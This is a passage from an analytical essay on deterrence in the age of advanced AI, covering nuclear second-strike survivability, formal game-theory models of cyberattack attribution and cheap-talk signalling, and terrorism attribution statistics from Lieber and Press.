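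Governments can also make retaliation more certain by taking people out of the decision. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system was meant to trigger retaliation if the country's leadership was gone. *AI Arms and Influence* mentions experimental findings that automated nuclear threats may be more believable because humans have less control over them. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) expect that frightened states might turn to such systems or let more officers order a launch, and warn that either would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. The superpowers took decades to develop procedures for managing dangers like these. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), no comparable procedures exist yet for AI more advanced than its makers.

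### When losing contests does matter

The peer-state calculation assumes that the attack leaves the defender able to hit back. A disarming strike is an attempt to remove that ability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when such a strike pays. It does so when the prize is larger than

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where π is the probability that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the cost of making the attempt. Leave out I and set D at 1,000, as before. With a 50% chance of success, only a prize above 1,000 would justify the strike. At 91% a prize of about 100 is enough, and at 99% a prize of about 10. A state that hopes to gain 100 is therefore safe to live beside until it thinks it has about a 91% chance of disarming its rival. The defender can lose most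 of its other contests, but it must keep that figure down.

Below-threshold attacks are another exception. American nuclear weapons do not stop a rival from stealing files, just as they did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, an example Goldstein and Salib give. Suppose each theft is worth 1 to a rival, and the only punishment it takes seriously would do it 5 units of harm and has a 10% chance of happening. The expected harm is 0.5, so the rival gains by stealing. After 100 successful thefts it has gained 100, as much as from the large attack it did not dare to make. The AI defender's skill does matter here, because if it stops more than half of the attempts, each attempt is worth less than 0.5 on average and stealing is no longer worthwhile.

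Global Security Review's *The AI Revolution's Outsized Impact on Deterrence* describes a hypothetical way this might end. China steals American AI code, launches cyberattacks, intimidates scientists and eventually kills some of them. The United States threatens nuclear war and China stops, but by then China has crippled the American AI industry and can build superintelligence first. A real government would probably react well before the assassinations. A rival also cannot be sure how far it can go before provoking a response, as Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. NATO countries have never said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before they shoot it down, and he thinks the uncertainty makes Russia more careful. Such uncertainty seems less likely to deter computer theft, which states already treat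 as normal.

Attribution can also come too late. Generous and colleagues worry about biological weapons that take a long time to show their effects, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI-made disinformation that hides the culprit. Delaney lists a cruder method, in which a state covertly hires local criminals to cut the cables of a rival's data centres. If the sabotage delays an AI project by six months and investigators need nine months to find out who paid for it, the saboteur may have a lead that later punishment cannot undo. Doubt about who carried out one attack also makes it easier for other attackers to avoid blame. A defender that shortened the investigation to a few weeks would strengthen deterrence even if it never blocked an attack.

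The last exception is a prize so large that no punishment outweighs it. Some strategists think superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field, would be such a prize. The first country to have it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist. A state that expects a rival to get there first has a similar motive, since it may think it has little left to lose. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. This is the reasoning behind predictions that states will sabotage each other's AI projects.

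Pruet and colleagues argue that a trailing state's incentive to attack depends on how suddenly the leader's AI advantage arrives. If the advantage grows gradually, the trailing state loses more by attacking than by waiting. If a small lead quickly becomes decisive, attacking early may look like the lesser evil. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes a sudden advantage, in which the first country to build an AGI that serves it dominates the other completely and leaves it no second strike to threaten. But if the loser's nuclear missiles still work, the winner's dominance is incomplete, and winning is worth less than the model assumes. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic weight and still cannot make it do much that it does not want to do.

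### Could very advanced AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

A country can escape retaliation from a nuclear power in three ways: destroy its weapons, cut off the orders to launch them, or shoot down the missiles it launches. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI will help with all three but probably will not make any of them reliable enough for a country to risk its survival on. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a country with a large lead in AI could make all three feasible by the mid-2030s, because the main protection for retaliation so far has been the expense of defeating it.

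Submarines are the hardest targets. The attacker has to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar barely penetrates seawater. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. AI could combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the defender can broadcast recordings of submarines as decoys. A single submarine that escapes may carry as many as 200 warheads. Pimpale answers that radar satellites can sometimes see the wake of a moving submarine, that some laser sensors can detect one within 200 metres of the surface, and that underwater drones could then follow it. He acknowledges that the satellites give only temporary sightings and the lasers need clear weather. Continuous tracking would therefore depend on the drones, and most existing ones cannot stay out for long or communicate over long distances without revealing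 themselves.

That could change if AI speeds up research. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as a century would have brought at the old rate, while the newest American missile submarines should serve until late in this century. Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and say that nobody can yet measure how much AI accelerates science.

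Truck-mounted missiles look more vulnerable. Winter-Levy conceded that finding them in satellite images is the kind of task AI already does well, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them. Better searching would greatly shrink the area an attacker had to bomb. But netting over roads, dummy trucks and faster driving are cheap countermeasures that make the search harder, and none requires advanced AI.

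The two sides disagree about the cost of missile defence. Winter-Levy cited a cost of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. Pimpale gives a simplified example in which a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, which makes defence hopeless. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, defence would be cheaper than attack. That would be a hundredfold fall, but he forecasts a fall of about tenfold, which would only make the two costs equal.

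Even making rockets ten times cheaper would be difficult. In the accounts of two rocket companies, Pimpale found that research and development took 28–48% of spending and administration 21–22%. If AI did all of that work for free, building and launching would still cost 31–51% of the original total, so rockets would become two or three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, AI would also have to remove most of the cost of production, which includes welding and raw materials. Pimpale does have evidence that parts could get much cheaper. The star trackers that satellites steer by can cost over $100,000, although their components may cost only a few thousand.

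The best reason to take Pimpale seriously is that an attacker can combine methods. Suppose a first strike destroys 95% of 300 warheads and missile defences then stop 90% of the remaining 15. On average, one or two would get through. People who study nuclear strategy disagree about whether that would be enough to deter an attack. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think any surviving force able to destroy cities is a sufficient deterrent. American policy has long put more weight on limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

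Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would struggle to prevent nuclear retaliation. He argues that states can physically isolate their nuclear command networks, and that more exotic methods, such as a swarm of miniature drones setting off small explosions to jam missile launchers, would probably not work everywhere at once. He expects that potentially dozens of warheads would survive and that the victim would probably launch them. He gives reasons for this view but no calculation, and he counts it as one argument against expecting a decisive advantage.

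Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether superintelligent AI could disable a rival's nuclear weapons. They report the claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that it could find the weapons with new sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. But they note that nuclear weapons are old, simple machines with no network connection to hack. A desperate state could also threaten to blow up its own stockpile where it stands and risk a nuclear winter, which no missile defence can prevent. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told The Washington Times (2025) that superintelligence might produce a missile shield or make the oceans transparent, exposing submarines. Edward Geist of RAND expects AI to help the side that hides. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he describes it as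 a possible "fog of war machine" that would make deception more effective.

Leaders would also have to trust the AI. Lalwani asked whether a president who was told that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it, and whether he would then risk American cities without being able to test the claim. When the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union. Pimpale thinks this restraint might weaken because very accurate missiles could carry small warheads and kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions.

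Pimpale and his opponents disagree least about speed. Winter-Levy accepts that if AI improves faster than states can adapt, there may be dangerous periods in which a disarming strike looks possible. Something similar happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union. A state would see a rival's new fleet of satellites or underwater drones, but it might not notice a sudden improvement in how the rival analyses data it already has. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes the pessimistic view that existing arsenals protect states only for a while, and that states without comparable AI will not improve their forces fast enough.

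Fear of such a strike could be dangerous well before anyone can carry one out. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the mere impression that a rival can find the missiles might undermine deterrence. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way inspectors count missiles, so two governments may reach very different conclusions about who is ahead. The one that feels threatened may put its forces on hair-trigger alert and lose the decision time that a surviving arsenal was supposed to provide.

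For now, the evidence suggests that a restricted AI defender needs only to keep retaliation possible, which is easier than winning. Retaliation looks likely to survive, and many of the measures that protect it are simple. The larger danger comes from what a rival's laboratories and factories produce. Restricting the AI that guards a network does not increase that danger, but slowing all of a country's military research would, because the country must discover that its submarines are becoming detectable before a rival does. Submarines also take years to replace. Construction of the first of the new American missile submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Generous and colleagues therefore advise keeping many different means of retaliation ready, so that no single breakthrough defeats them all, though they admit that this could start an arms race.

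## Formal models: deterrence when the attacker is uncertain

Keeping the means of retaliation intact does not deter an attacker who expects somebody else to get the blame. The calculations so far gave each attacker its own fixed chance of punishment, but that chance also depends on the other suspects, because a defender that finds damage in its networks has to decide which suspect probably caused it. Baliga and colleagues modeled that decision mathematically in their 2020 paper.

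### The players, the signal and three errors

The model has one defender and n possible attackers. With probability γ (gamma), one attacker, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to attack and either attacks or holds back. Otherwise, nobody has an opportunity.

The defender does not see what happened. It sees a signal, which stands for all the evidence it has, such as the systems affected, the location of the servers and the style of the code. One possible signal, the null signal, means that everything looks normal. Every other signal suggests an attack, and some of them fit one attacker better than another. The defender can go wrong in three ways:

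- A false alarm is apparent evidence of an attack when nobody attacked.
- A detection failure is an attack that the defender does not notice, as when Iranian engineers put the damage from Stuxnet down to faulty parts.
- Misidentification is what happened in 1998, when the Pentagon at first blamed Iraq for intrusions by three teenagers.

An attacker gains x from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. So x measures the gain relative to the harm that retaliation would do, and an attacker whose x is above 1 cannot be deterred. The defender loses K when it is attacked. If it retaliates against the guilty party, it gains y, because retaliation may interrupt the attack, discourage later ones or satisfy an angry public. If it retaliates against an innocent party, it gets y − 1, which is a loss. K is always larger than y, so an attack leaves the defender worse off even if it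 retaliates against the guilty party. Each player knows its own x or y, but knows only how likely each value is for the others.

### When the attacker attacks and the defender retaliates

Attacker i attacks if its gain is above a cutoff:

x*ᵢ = Σₛ [π(s|i) − π(s|0)] × rᵢ(s)

Here π(s|i) is the probability of signal s when attacker i attacks, and π(s|0) is its probability when nobody attacks. rᵢ(s) is the probability that the defender retaliates against i after seeing s, and Σₛ sums over all signals. The sum is how much attacking raises i's chance of suffering retaliation. If that chance is 45% when i attacks and 5% when it doesn't, the cutoff is 0.40, and i attacks only for a gain worth more than 40% of the harm from retaliation.

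The 5% comes from false alarms, which make holding back less worthwhile. The calculation excludes retaliation for a rival's attack because i could not have prevented it by holding back.

The defender, having seen signal s, works out how likely it is that i is guilty:

βᵢ(s) = γ pᵢ π(s|i) / { n π(s|0) + γ Σⱼ pⱼ [π(s|j) − π(s|0)] }

In this formula, pᵢ is the probability that i attacks when it has the opportunity, and the sum in the denominator runs over all attackers j, including i. The numerator is proportional to the chance that i attacked and left this evidence. The denominator is proportional to the chance of the same evidence from any cause, including a false alarm. Suppose there are two suspects, the evidence fits both equally well, and false alarms never happen. If one suspect attacks three times as often as the other, the defender should be 75% sure that the more frequent attacker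 was responsible.

The defender retaliates against i when

yᵢ > 1 − βᵢ(s)

The right-hand side is the probability that i is innocent. A defender with a y of 0.3 therefore retaliates only when it is more than 70% sure that i is guilty. Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender never retaliates after the null signal.

These three formulas depend on one another because the attackers' choices affect whom the defender suspects, its suspicions affect when it retaliates, and the prospect of retaliation affects the attackers' choices. In an equilibrium, no player would want to change their own choice given everyone else's. Baliga and colleagues proved that their model always has exactly one equilibrium.

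### How one attacker gives another cover

Their main result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, perhaps because it now has more to gain, the others attack more too. Because the first attacker attacks more often, the defender suspects it more whenever the evidence is ambiguous and suspects the others less. The defender then retaliates less often against the others, which lowers their cutoffs for attacking. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga gave the example of an America that already suspects Russia: "anybody can hack us and we would think it's likely Russia."

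The process stops before everyone attacks all the time, because suspicion is relative. If every attacker doubled its rate of attack, each would be at least as suspect as before and would face at least as much retaliation. In models of crime waves, by contrast, more crime overstretches the police, so the same town can settle into either a low or a high level of crime.

A government that watches only its worst enemies therefore makes a mistake. Baliga and colleagues criticise the 2018 American cyber strategy for concentrating on China and Russia. Ignoring other potential attackers encourages them to attack, and their attacks then make China and Russia less likely suspects.

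An attacker can also use a false flag to disguise its attack as someone else's. In an extension of the model, one attacker can imitate any of the others. Other things being equal, it prefers to imitate an attacker that is aggressive, easy to detect and easy to identify. Being easy to identify matters because if a country's real attacks nearly always point to that country, evidence pointing there is very convincing. Better forensics against one rival can therefore make that rival more attractive to imitate.

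### An illustration with one state and one group

The following example uses the paper's equations with invented numbers. Opportunities to attack are rare, there are no false alarms, and the defender detects 80% of attacks. The traces fit both suspects equally well. The state's gain from attacking and the defender's benefit from retaliating are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

With these assumptions, the defender's belief that the state is guilty is p/(p + q), where p is the state's probability of attacking when it can and q is now the other suspect's. Because the benefit y is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the probability of retaliation equals that belief. The state's cutoff is then 0.8 × p/(p + q), and it attacks whenever its gain is higher, so

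p = 1 − 0.8p/(p + q)

If the state is the only suspect, q is 0 and p is 20%. If the other suspect is an identical rival state, p and q are both 60%. If the other suspect is instead an undeterrable group that attacks at every opportunity, q is 1, the equation becomes p² + 0.8p − 1 = 0, and p is about 68%.

| Other suspects | Traces | Share of opportunities at which the state attacks |
|---|---|---|
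| None | Fit the state | 20% |
| An identical state | Fit both | 60% |
| One group that always attacks | Fit both | 68% |
| Five groups that always attack | Fit all six | 88% |
| One group that always attacks | Point to the right suspect 90% of the time | 43% |
| One group that always attacks | Always tell the two apart | 20% |

The state's return address and the defender's willingness to retaliate stay the same throughout this table, yet the group's presence alone more than triples the state's rate of attack. Undeterrable small actors can therefore do harm beyond their own attacks, by making it harder to deter states that would otherwise hold back.

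Detecting more attacks does little to solve this problem. If the defender detected 95% of attacks instead of 80%, the state would still attack at 63% of its opportunities when the group is also a suspect. Identifying which of the two attacked works much better. But even with evidence that points to the right attacker nine times out of ten, the state attacks about twice as often as it would if it were the only suspect.

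Blocking the group's attacks also helps to deter the state, so an AI that can beat only weak attackers may still be useful against a strong one. Suppose a restricted AI defender stops nine out of ten of the group's attacks, and a blocked attack leaves no damage to blame anyone for. The group's effective rate of attack falls to 10%, and the state's falls from 68% to 37%, even though the AI stops none of the state's attacks.

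All of this depends on the group being a believable suspect. Three amateurs would give a state no cover for an operation that took a large staff and a year of preparation, because investigators would not suspect them. Investigators do sometimes confuse small groups with states, as the Pentagon did in 1998. States would have this kind of cover more often if AI gave small groups the skills of a state, or if, as *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests, attackers came to share the same tools.

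### Better attribution can help or backfire

Baliga and colleagues show that some improvements in the evidence always strengthen deterrence, while others may not. Reducing false alarms always helps because it makes every remaining alarm more convincing and makes holding back safer for potential attackers. Detecting attacks that the defender used to miss helps if the defender can correctly identify the newly detected attackers, or if the new detections are, on average, no harder to attribute than the old ones.

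Missing an attack can even improve deterrence. Suppose a defender detects some of a group's attacks but is never sure enough to retaliate against the group. Detecting those attacks deters nobody and confuses the evidence against other suspects, so the defender would deter the other suspects better if it never noticed the group's attacks.

Two kinds of improvement can backfire. The first is detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute. In an invented example, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israel's attacks, and the rest leave traces that look Israeli. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go unnoticed, to look Israeli or to look unmistakably Saudi. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. When Iran sees traces that look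 Israeli, it is therefore 76% sure that Israel attacked, which is just enough for it to retaliate.

Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi. Saudi-looking traces are now weaker evidence of a Saudi attack, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which starts attacking at every opportunity. Some of the extra Saudi attacks look Israeli. When Iran sees Israeli-looking traces, its confidence that Israel attacked is now below 75%, so it stops retaliating against Israel as well. Iran now detects every Israeli attack but never retaliates, and both countries attack it more often.

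Refining evidence that was already good enough to act on is the other kind of improvement that can backfire. In the paper's example, the United States sees signs of a North Korean attack after 75% of real attacks and on 25% of the occasions when there was no attack. North Korea attacks 25% of the time. American investigators then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses and that they can find in a quarter of its attacks. Finding the code makes them certain, but they become more doubtful of signs that appear without it, because a real attack might have contained the code. The United States now always retaliates when it finds the code, but when it sees only the other signs it retaliates a third of the time, down from two-thirds. The chance that a North Korean attack brings retaliation falls from 50% to about 42%, and North Korea's rate of attack rises to 33%.

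These examples prove that better evidence can weaken deterrence, but not that it often does. Baliga and colleagues chose the numbers to produce the effect, and Iran's 76% was barely above its threshold to begin with. The examples also assume that the attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. If the attackers don't know that the evidence has improved, the defender can only be better off, because it retaliates more accurately and the attackers don't change their behaviour.

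The Iranian example is the most relevant one for a restricted AI defender. An AI that searches a power grid's records for intrusions could find thousands that nobody had noticed. If it cannot identify who was behind them, the findings may make a government less sure of the attributions it has already made.

### Committing to a policy in advance

In the model so far, the defender decides whether to retaliate only after seeing the evidence. By then the attack is over, and deterring it is no longer a reason to retaliate. A defender that could commit to a retaliation policy beforehand would take deterrence into account when choosing that policy. Governments can partly commit themselves by publishing a doctrine and penalising commanders who depart from it.

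Baliga and colleagues prove that the best such commitment never makes any attacker attack more, and that it includes harsher retaliation after some signals, though not necessarily all. Their example has two grades of evidence and a single attacker, whose gain is either 0.25 or 1 with equal probability. The weak evidence appears a third of the time whether or not there was an attack. The strong evidence appears half the time after an attack and a sixth of the time otherwise.

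Without a commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either grade of evidence. Retaliating after weak evidence has no deterrent effect, because the attacker is just as likely to face it if it doesn't attack. The cutoff therefore depends only on retaliation after strong evidence, and is (1/2 − 1/6) × 1/2, or about 0.17. Both of the attacker's possible gains exceed this, so it attacks at every opportunity. The best commitment is to retaliate 75% of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence. This raises the cutoff to 0.25, which is just enough to deter the attacker when its gain is small, so it attacks at only half of its opportunities.

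Another reason to respond less aggressively after weak evidence is that when a policy works, attacks become rarer, so a larger share of the remaining alarms are false. This counts against a proposal by the security writers Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack that comes from their territory. A server's location is weak evidence of who attacked, and somebody who wanted two countries to fight could exploit such a rule.

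Under the best commitment, the defender also aims its extra threats at the attackers who are easiest to deter, who are not necessarily the most aggressive. A threat changes an attacker's behaviour only if that attacker is close to its cutoff for attacking and the evidence would point to it as the culprit. By this reasoning, a government should direct its threats at states and use denial against groups it cannot deter.

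Baliga and colleagues also find that giving the defender a more destructive weapon never weakens deterrence in their model, but giving it a milder one can. This is because a defender that is unsure of the culprit will be tempted to use the milder weapon instead of the one that attackers feared. They acknowledge that the model omits some objections to answering cyberattacks with nuclear weapons, such as the danger of making their first use seem normal.

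### Claims of strength that nobody can check

A country can display its missiles, but it cannot show a rival how it would break into the rival's power grid, because the rival would repair the flaw. It can only claim to have the means. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) examines whether such claims can deter anyone. Economists call them cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice to make and that nobody can verify.

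The model builds on Baliga and colleagues' model but has only one attacker. The defender knows whether it is strong or weak, and either tells the attacker the truth or lies. The attacker then decides whether to attack. Finally, the defender sees imperfect evidence and decides whether to retaliate.

An earlier version of the paper, *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), begins with the case in which the attacker already knows the defender's strength. If attribution is reasonably good, the attacker attacks with probability

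f × w / (d × r + f × w)

where d is the chance of an alarm after an attack, f is the chance of a false alarm, w is what a mistaken retaliation costs the defender, and r is what a correct one gains it. If d is 90%, f is 10%, w is 1 and r is 0.5, the attacker attacks 18% of the time. Halving the false alarms brings this down to 10%. The size of the punishment does not appear in the formula. A harsher punishment lets the defender retaliate less often, but it does not reduce the number of attacks.

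The probability of an attack is never zero as long as false alarms happen. If the attacker never attacked, the defender would treat every alarm as false and not retaliate, so attacking would pay. A defender that committed in advance to retaliating could avoid this problem.

When the defender's strength is secret, its claims cannot always be truthful. If the attacker believed them, one kind of defender would gain by lying, usually a weak one claiming to be strong. But the claims can still carry some information. In one numerical example, the defender is strong 40% of the time. A strong defender always says so, and a weak one claims to be strong 44% of the time. The attacker attacks about 72% of the time, compared with 77% in an equilibrium where it ignores the claims.

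The reduction comes from admissions of weakness, not claims of strength. By the paper's formulas, the attacker attacks 87% of the time after a defender claims to be strong and 41% of the time after it admits weakness. In this equilibrium, a defender that claims to be strong retaliates whatever the evidence shows, so the attacker expects to lose just as much by holding back. The threat lacks the assurance, needed for deterrence, that restraint will reduce the risk of retaliation. A defender that admits weakness provides that assurance because it retaliates only when it sees signs of an attack.

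The improvement from 77% to 72% also depends on which equilibrium the players reach. With the same numbers, there is another equilibrium in which the attacker ignores the claims and attacks only 41% of the time. Welburn and colleagues leave open how the players would arrive at one rather than another.

In a second case, the claims raise the rate of attack from 26% to 73%, yet the defender ends up slightly better off because more of its retaliation hits a guilty party and more of the attacks come when it is strong enough to respond well. Welburn and colleagues call this "anti-deterrence" and ask whether deterrence should always be the goal. But in their example, correct retaliation makes up for 70–90% of the damage from an attack. That might be true of a minor intrusion that the defender can interrupt, but not of a long national blackout or an epidemic, so the result is no reason to welcome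 attacks of that kind.

### When to name the attacker

*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models the victim's decision whether to accuse anyone. In its "blame game", the attacker is either vulnerable to blame or not. An invulnerable attacker might be untraceable or have nothing the victim can hit. The victim may or may not know which kind of attacker it faces.

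Accusing a vulnerable attacker brings the victim a gain g. Accusing an invulnerable one costs it C, because it looks powerless or provokes another attack. Staying silent costs n, mainly in public anger. (These letters have new meanings here.) A victim that does not know the attacker's type should accuse it if the probability that it is vulnerable is above

(C − n) / (g + C)

If C is 10, n is 2 and g is 6, the victim should be more than 50% sure. If public anger raises n to 6, the threshold falls to 25%. Public anger can thus push a government into accusing a country on much weaker grounds.

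The condition for deterring a vulnerable attacker is much like the basic condition for deterrence. If the victim is not confident enough to accuse on suspicion alone, the attacker holds back only when the chance that the victim knows the attacker's type is greater than the attacker's gain from attacking divided by its loss if accused. An invulnerable attacker always attacks. The victim may then do best to say nothing even if it knows who did it, which is how Edwards and colleagues explain Syria's silence after Israel bombed a nuclear site there.

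They conclude that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own attribution and should instead reduce what attackers gain or increase what they lose. This follows partly from the game's assumption that an attacker's vulnerability is fixed before play begins. But some attackers are invulnerable only because nobody can trace their attacks, and better forensics would make them vulnerable. The conclusion therefore holds for a fanatic or a group with no fixed location to retaliate against, but not for a state that is merely hiding its involvement.

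Edwards and colleagues also find that stable peace between two states requires both to be vulnerable, and that a third party can break it. If a small group attacks one state and that state blames the other, the accused state becomes a victim too and may retaliate. Baliga and colleagues, by contrast, mention that a state that cannot tell who hit it may not hit anyone, so poor attribution might sometimes stop a conflict from spreading. Neither paper establishes which effect is stronger.

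### What the models leave out

The largest omission is credibility. To isolate the problem of attribution, Baliga and colleagues assume that y is never negative, so a defender that is certain of the culprit is always willing to retaliate. But if a government expects to lose by retaliating, with a y of −0.2 for example, the condition y > 1 − β is not met even when β is 100%, so better evidence will not make it retaliate. The Stimson Center (2025) argues that deterring cyberattacks is mainly a matter of political resolve, since companies can help trace an attack but only governments can impose sanctions or retaliate diplomatically.

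*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) begins to fill this gap for alliances. It examines which voting rules deter best when a coalition uses a rule fixed in advance to decide whether to retaliate. Suppose, for example, that each of five allies votes independently, with a 70% chance of voting to retaliate after a real attack and a 10% chance after a false alarm. Under majority rule, the coalition retaliates after 84% of real attacks and 0.9% of false alarms. Under a unanimity rule, it almost never retaliates by mistake, but it retaliates after only 17% of real attacks, which is too few to deter an attacker who is deterred only by a retaliation chance of at least 20%. The paper's model is deliberately simple, and only the adversary makes strategic choices.

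The models also include little about denial, representing defences mainly as a reduction in what an attacker gains. They do not distinguish large attacks from small ones, so they cannot show whether a defender should save its threats for the worst attacks and tolerate constant minor intrusions. Baliga and colleagues list this among the questions for later work. The models also treat each attacker's gain as secret. That might change if AI systems decided whether to attack, because a defender that captured one could test how it responded to threats, as *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* points out. But the attacker could then update the system and make the test worthless.

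Nobody fitted these models to data. The proofs show that certain effects follow from certain assumptions, and the numbers are only illustrations. The direction of the cover effect is more reliable than its size. If the state in the illustration could gain at most 0.5 from an attack instead of 1, it would never attack when it was the only suspect, and it would attack at 48% of its opportunities instead of 68% when the undeterrable group was also a suspect. Edwards and colleagues concede that policymakers would find it hard to put reasonable values on any of their model's parameters. A rival's gain from an attack, or a government's real willingness to retaliate, may be impossible to measure from outside. How often victims manage to identify their attackers is easier to estimate, because governments and security companies publish many of their findings.

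## Counts: how often attackers are identified

Governments have tried hardest to identify their attackers after terrorist attacks. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press use that record to argue against the fear that a hostile state might give a nuclear weapon to a terrorist group, let it destroy a city, and escape retaliation because nobody could trace the bomb. This fear was one of the main justifications for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. If it is sound, any state can get around deterrence by attacking through a small actor.

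### The terrorism data

No terrorist group has ever set off a nuclear weapon, so Lieber and Press studied conventional attacks in the Global Terrorism Database, which an American research consortium compiles. Their sample covered more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*. They counted an attack as attributed if the database's researchers had identified the attacker. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, reports that 40–45% of attacks were attributed, depending on the coding rule.

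Attackers are identified more often when their attacks kill more people. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) reports an identification rate of 40% for attacks that killed at most four people and 73% for those that killed more than 100. The rate was 97% (36 of 37) for attacks that killed ten or more people on the territory of the United States or a major ally.

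Lieber and Press think the pattern arises because governments put more effort into finding the culprits when an attack does more harm. Their International Security policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, says investigators have identified attackers through phone intercepts, computer surveillance, informants, routine police work and tips from allies. Lieber and Press argue that investigators have rarely needed nuclear forensics, the science of matching bomb material to the reactor or mine it came from, and that American officials therefore worry too much about gaps in it.

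Another possible explanation is that groups boast about their deadliest attacks. Min's *Taking Responsibility* used the same database and found that extremists are more likely to claim attacks that cause casualties or involve suicide. But groups claimed only 12.4% of attacks from 1998 to 2011 (American University, 2014), so even if every claim had led to an identification, claims would explain less than a third of the 40–45%. They may explain much more of the 97%, because that figure covers only attacks with many deaths. Whether identification depends on a claim matters for deterrence, because a group that wants to stay hidden can choose not to make one.

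The 97% also comes from a small sample of 36 successes in 37 cases, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 86% to nearly 100%. More than a quarter of the deadliest attacks worldwide had no identified perpetrator, so a high death toll does not guarantee that the attacker will be identified. The victim's intelligence services and allies probably matter too.

### From the group to its sponsor

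Identifying the group would not deter a state that expected its sponsorship to stay hidden. Lieber and Press therefore need to show that investigators could trace the group to its sponsor, and they rely on a short list of suspects instead of an attribution rate. Few countries sponsor terrorism, and most groups have only one or two sponsors. In 2013 Pakistan was the only sponsor that had a nuclear weapon or enough material to make one.

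A state would also want a competent group that it had worked with for years, because the group would have to carry out the attack and then keep the secret indefinitely. Pakistan would hardly entrust its survival to Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors, nor would Iran rely on Lashkar-e-Taiba, which is based in Pakistan. But the groups a state can trust are the ones people already associate with it. If Iran acquired a bomb, there would be two suspects, but the group's identity would probably still show which of them was responsible.

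Lieber and Press note in *The Sham of All Fears* (2013) that a leader who did not fear retaliation would have little reason to involve terrorists, since he could use his own missiles or special forces. Giving terrorists a bomb makes sense only for a leader who fears retaliation and expects to remain anonymous. Lieber and Press conclude that such a leader would be taking nearly the same risk as in a direct attack.

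Even mediocre attribution should be enough to deter a leader from sponsoring nuclear terrorism, because the punishment is so large. Suppose a leader values the attack at 100 and would lose 1,000 from retaliation, so that a chance of punishment above 10% deters him. If investigators identify the group 97% of the time, trace it to the sponsor half the time, and the victim then retaliates half the time, the chance of punishment is about 24%. With the worldwide identification rate of 73%, it is still about 18%.

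### Theft, doubt and attackers who expect to be caught

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepts the argument but thinks the danger it addresses is unlikely, and that terrorists are more likely to steal nuclear material than to receive a bomb from a government. The world had about 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 2013, and the amount needed for one crude weapon is far smaller than the uncertainty in that total. Leah adds that the material could come from an individual, such as the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. No government decides to attack in either case, so the threat of punishment has no such decision to influence.

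Threats might still make governments guard their stocks better. Leah quotes the political scientist Graham Allison, who asked whether leaders would do more to prevent theft if they expected to be held accountable for stolen weapons. Perhaps they would, but a government that was robbed despite trying hard to prevent it would then face the same punishment as one that helped the thieves. This would weaken the assurance on which deterrence depends and give the robbed government a reason to hide the theft instead of warning others.

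A reader of *The Sham of All Fears* suggested that a state could falsely claim that a small part of its own security services had robbed it. Press replied by imagining an adviser who proposes to Iran's supreme leader that Hezbollah destroy Tel Aviv and Haifa, and that Iran then say a rogue commander stole the bombs. Press predicted that the adviser would be hanged. This is a good answer for a leader who is considering a deception, but it does not address a commander who really has acted alone, which Press treats as a separate danger.

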